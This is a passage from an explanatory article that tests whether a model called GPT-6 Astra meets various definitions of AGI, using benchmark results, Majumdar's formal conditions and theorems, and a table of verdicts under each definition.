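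| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through typed commands | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert-level questions | 57.2% | Not given | 65.0% |
| AutomationBench | Office workflows | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |

These figures show large gains over OpenAI's previous model, but the announcement gives no human scores for the same tests. A score of 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench could be better or worse than an office worker's. The OSWorld figure includes credit for partly finished tasks, so it doesn't mean that Astra completed 72.6 per cent of them.

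Astra also contributed to new mathematics. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that bound to 240. Astra helped lower it to 186. Astra also improved part of a formula for unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years.

Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The AGI Society points out that when a company achieves something with several systems, not all of it is evidence about any one of them. The Navier–Stokes work is evidence that Astra can check a proof, which is a demanding task,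 but not that it can find one.

Goertzel told Musser that Astra did only what he could do on his own, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The results on prime numbers are evidence against this as a general judgement, since nobody had found them before. But they come from one field, and Goertzel was describing his own work with the model.

### What a complete claim would contain

Majumdar requires a claim of AGI to specify a system, tasks, weights, a score and a resource budget. Brockman and Huang specified only the system. OpenAI's benchmark results include tasks and scores but usually no fixed budget, because OpenAI reports the best score at any level of reasoning effort. OSWorld is an exception, with Astra taking about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

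Majumdar then sets nine conditions for AGI. A system has to perform well on most tasks by weight, master new tasks after limited practice, benefit from earlier tasks, combine its skills, and cope with small changes to a task. It also has to pursue broadly stated goals, gain from using tools, judge how likely it is to succeed, and obey constraints. Oddly, a system that gets full marks without tools fails, because tools cannot improve its score.

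Majumdar proves that changing only the weights given to tasks can change the verdict. In OpenAI's own figures, for example, Astra beats Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath but loses to it on Humanity's Last Exam. With a task distribution of just these two tests, Astra would have the higher average only if FrontierMath got more than 44 per cent of the weight. Across all six tests in the table, Astra's average could be anywhere between 41.4 and 97.6 per cent, depending on the weights chosen.

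The more narrowly a system passes a definition, the smaller the change in tasks needed to reverse the verdict. Suppose a definition allows failure on 5 per cent of tasks, and a system fails 40 out of 1,000 equally weighted tasks. Replacing 11 tasks that it passes with 11 that it fails would raise its failures to 51, one above the limit. Majumdar's proof that no system can be robust against every kind of change does not account for this margin, because it counts any failure as disqualifying even when the condition allows some.

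A tester should therefore publish the margin as well as the verdict, and the margin has to be larger than the sampling error. If the 1,000 tasks are a random sample from a much larger set, 40 failures put the true failure rate between about 2.8 and 5.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, so the system may or may not meet the 5 per cent limit. Smaller tests are much less conclusive. Epoch AI gave Astra 11 tasks from its own staff's work, and a system that failed 24 per cent of such tasks would still pass all 11 about one time in twenty.

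Majumdar's certification theorem states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every system, whether it is AGI from its description. A program could first run a calculation that might never finish and, if it does finish, then behave exactly like a system that meets the definition. That program is AGI only if the calculation finishes. An algorithm that could judge every such program could therefore tell which calculations finish, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do this.

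This argument fails once the budget includes a time limit. If a system has an hour for each task, the tester can wait an hour and count any unfinished task as a failure. The tester can run every task on a finite list, repeating runs if the system's answers vary. Majumdar's form includes a budget, but the proof treats systems with a budget as arbitrary programs. The theorem therefore rules out a universal certificate for programs without limits, and has little bearing on a test of one model under stated conditions.

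Majumdar also concludes that an AI cannot certify an improved successor as AGI, so self-improvement plans that depend on such certification are "ill-posed". An AI could still test its successor on a sample of tasks and accept a known risk of error, as human developers do.

### The verdicts

The table below fills in Majumdar's form for the definitions of AGI and intelligence discussed so far. "Cannot be said" means that a definition sets no usable threshold or that nobody has published the necessary test results.

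| Definition | Tasks and weights | Score | Resource budget | Threshold | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud's original definition | Industrial and military work; no weights | Ability to take a person's place | None | Almost any phase of operations | Cannot be said: no tests in such work |
| Universal intelligence | All computable environments; simpler ones weigh more | Expected reward | None | None | Cannot be said: no threshold, and nobody can calculate the score |
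| Median person, in *From AGI to ASI* | Most cognitive tasks; no list | Comparison with people | None | Median person | Cannot be said: no task list |
| Bounded optimality | Chosen by the user | Average value of results | One stated machine | No better program exists | Cannot be said: nobody knows the best program for its hardware |
| Goertzel's efficient intelligence, and Yudkowsky's informal version | Many situations; weights chosen by the user | Goals achieved, relative to resources | Part of the score | None | Cannot be said: no threshold |
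| Wang's definition | Any task the system can read; no weights | Adaptation | Too small for the tasks it may face | No level of ability | Does not qualify without its notes; with them, cannot be said |
| Xu's definition | Open environment; no weights | Improvement with experience | Limited compute | Further principles, left open | Cannot be said: the principles are missing |
| Bennett's artificial scientist | Everything a human scientist can do; no weights | Tasks completed | Data and energy limit what it can complete | All of those tasks | Does not qualify: it fell short on research tasks that people do |
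| Compression of discoverable patterns | All data; no weights | Excess code length | Stated budget | Stated tolerance | Cannot be said: no test, and the best possible code is unknown |
| Logical induction, and its extension to decisions | Mathematical statements or decisions | Resistance to exploitation | Fast strategies only | No exploitation in the long run | Cannot be said: no finite test can settle it |
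| Ruthenis's exact AGI | None | Internal algorithm | None | The right algorithm | Cannot be said: nobody knows how to recognise it |
| Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency | Human range of tasks, weighted by value | Skill gained from knowledge and experience | Information, not compute | None | Cannot be said: nobody has measured its prior knowledge |
| Any human skill, at human efficiency | Every skill a person can acquire | Efficiency of learning | A person's, but the resource is unspecified | Human level | Cannot be said: most skills are untested |
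| Levels of AGI | Most non-physical tasks; no list | Percentile of skilled adults | None | 50th percentile for "Competent" | Qualifies as "Emerging"; "Competent" cannot be said |
| Ten cognitive faculties | Private tasks for each faculty, scored separately | Percentile of adults with secondary education | Same conditions as people | Behind people in no faculty | Cannot be said: no published profile |
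| Score out of 100 | Ten abilities, weighted equally | Points | None overall; speed earns points | 100 | Almost certainly does not qualify: its learning ends with the session |
| Chen and colleagues' definition | Human cognitive tasks; no weights | Convincing performance | None | "Almost all" tasks | Qualifies: they accept earlier models |
| Agüera y Arcas's definition | Anything one can ask in language | Range of requests it can handle | None | An open-ended range | Qualifies: he accepts earlier models |
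| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | All human tasks, plus useful ones beyond people | Speed of learning | Unclear | Better than people | Cannot be said: nobody has tested how far it could adapt |
| OpenAI's charter | Paid work; weights unclear | Better than people, with high autonomy | None | "Most" such work | Does not qualify: it falls short on office work and has no body |
| Reported profit test | Whatever customers buy | Profit it could generate | None | About $100 billion | Cannot be said: it depends on a forecast |
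| Nilsson's employment test | Ordinary jobs, counted by job | Acceptable work | None | The jobs people ordinarily do | Does not qualify: it falls short in sample jobs |
| Grace and colleagues' survey definition | Every task | Better and cheaper than workers | Cost below the worker's | All tasks | Does not qualify: people still do some tasks better |
| Majumdar's nine conditions | Chosen by the user | Chosen by the user | Chosen by the user | Chosen by the user | Cannot be said until someone supplies the numbers |

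OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans" is too vague for a row of its own. Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage have proposed a more specific standard, a list of ten difficult tasks. Completing eight would be strong evidence of generality. When Astra was released, Marcus wrote in a post quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI* that, as far as he knew, no AI had completed any of the tasks. He hoped someone would try Astra on them. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence.

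### Does memory outside the model count?

Whether Astra qualifies as AGI under Wang's definition depends on what counts as part of the system. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra learned the rules as it played, but Forrester notes that "the learning dies with the run". If Astra is just the trained network, it stops adapting after training, and Wang's rate of improvement falls to zero.

In OpenAI's programming tool Codex, Astra can also carry notes from one context window (the text a model can use at once) to the next, and search earlier windows for details it didn't write down. Brockman told Stratechery that it makes no real difference whether a system stores memories in its network or on a scratchpad, as long as it can learn and adapt to the user. This functional view fits Wang's definition fairly well, because Wang also judges a system by how it uses experience.

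Hendrycks and colleagues, who devised the score out of 100, would disagree, because they regard search tools as a workaround for missing memory. Astra scores 96.3 per cent on a test of retrieving information from texts of 500,000 to 1 million tokens, but the test does not measure whether it retains anything afterwards. To test Wang's condition, someone could give Astra the same kind of job every week for several months, let it keep its notes, and see whether its work continued to improve.

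### Is there a case for the charter?

OpenAI would find a verdict under the charter's definition the hardest to reject, because the company wrote that definition. Someone arguing that Astra meets it could cite the model's computer skills, its mathematics and the professional tasks it completes. But Astra still leaves much of the work undone in tests of office workflows and complex professional tasks, and Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back everything the model produced in the October trial of Epoch staff's jobs.

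Physical work makes it harder to argue that Astra meets the charter's definition. A rough estimate from Anthropic's figures on robots implies that a system without a body would have to outperform people at over 90 per cent of non-physical work to reach half of all work. Astra is far below this level. A supporter could exclude physical work, but the charter does not, and the evidence from Epoch would still count against Astra.

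OpenAI's announcement does not include a score on GDPval, the company's own collection of professional tasks. A good score would have helped its case. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* also noted that one of the company's economic benchmarks was missing. The omission does not show that Astra did badly, but OpenAI invoked AGI without publishing the result most relevant to its own definition.

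### How many failures are too many?

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at some trivial things an eight-year-old can do. If Walsh is right, Astra does not meet any definition, including Bennett's, that requires the ability to do every task people can do. It could still meet Chen and colleagues' definition, because "almost all" allows a few such failures.

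ARC Prize expects a future AGI to solve ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, which Astra did not do. But an average person would probably score even lower, so this requirement would also exclude most people. ARC Prize neither claims that Astra is AGI nor rules it out, which fits the evidence better than a firm verdict would.

### Would a newer model change the answers?

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 do better than the original Astra on several tests, but they do not change any verdict in the table. Both come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 when they can keep their reasoning, as the original Astra did.

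The verdict on the employment test was the most likely to change. Fable 5.2 did much better than GPT-6.2 Astra in Epoch AI's November trial, but neither met the standard for an employee on any task, so Fable 5.2 is closer to passing but still fails. The verdicts of "cannot be said" also stand, because those definitions lack a task list or threshold however good the model is.

### An earlier comparison with a different result

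*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* made a similar comparison in June 2026, before Astra came out. It presents DAF-AGI, a framework for judging claims that AGI has arrived. The paper sorts definitions into five families by what they measure and adds a sixth position, which rejects the idea of a single definition.

The author then tested a typical claim from the preceding years: that existing systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The evidence came from 2024 and 2025. The results compare with those for Astra as follows:

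| Family | Earlier systems | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Better performance on chosen tasks | Can qualify | Can qualify |
| Economic definitions | Undecided | Does not meet the charter |
| Levels of AGI | "Emerging" | At least "Emerging" |
| Score out of 100 | Does not qualify | Almost certainly does not |
| Efficiency of learning | Does not qualify | Cannot be said |
| No single definition | No verdict | No verdict |

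The claim could hold only under the first family of definitions, because that family lets the claimant choose the tasks. Astra would pass if the chosen task were FrontierMath and fail if it were AutomationBench. Hendrycks and colleagues require a system to match a "well-educated adult" across all ten abilities. The claim uses their phrase but counts only the tasks on which the systems do well, so it sounds stronger than it is.

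Two of the answers have changed since then. The economic verdict was undecided for lack of evidence about whether AI could replace workers. Epoch AI's trials have since provided some, though from a single employer. The verdict on learning was negative because the winning score in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition was 24 per cent. Astra scores 95.0 per cent on that test, so that reason no longer holds. This does not show that Astra qualifies, because it has not been measured with Chollet's formula or tested on the full range of human skills.

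A single author chose the study's definitions, sorted them into families and applied the criteria, and acknowledges that independent evaluators still need to try the method. The families leave out universal intelligence, Wang's definition and compression, so the finding that only one family could be used to certify the claim applies mainly to functional definitions.

DAF-AGI also includes questions about who wrote a definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it and who may revise it. OpenAI sells Astra, and Nvidia sells the chips that trained it. Nvidia also announced plans in 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, as 吴 reports. The claims could still be true despite these interests, but outsiders could not check them without a stated definition. Forrester's practice was better because it published its criteria a year in advance, but it also applied them itself and offers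 planning sessions to clients who accept the result.
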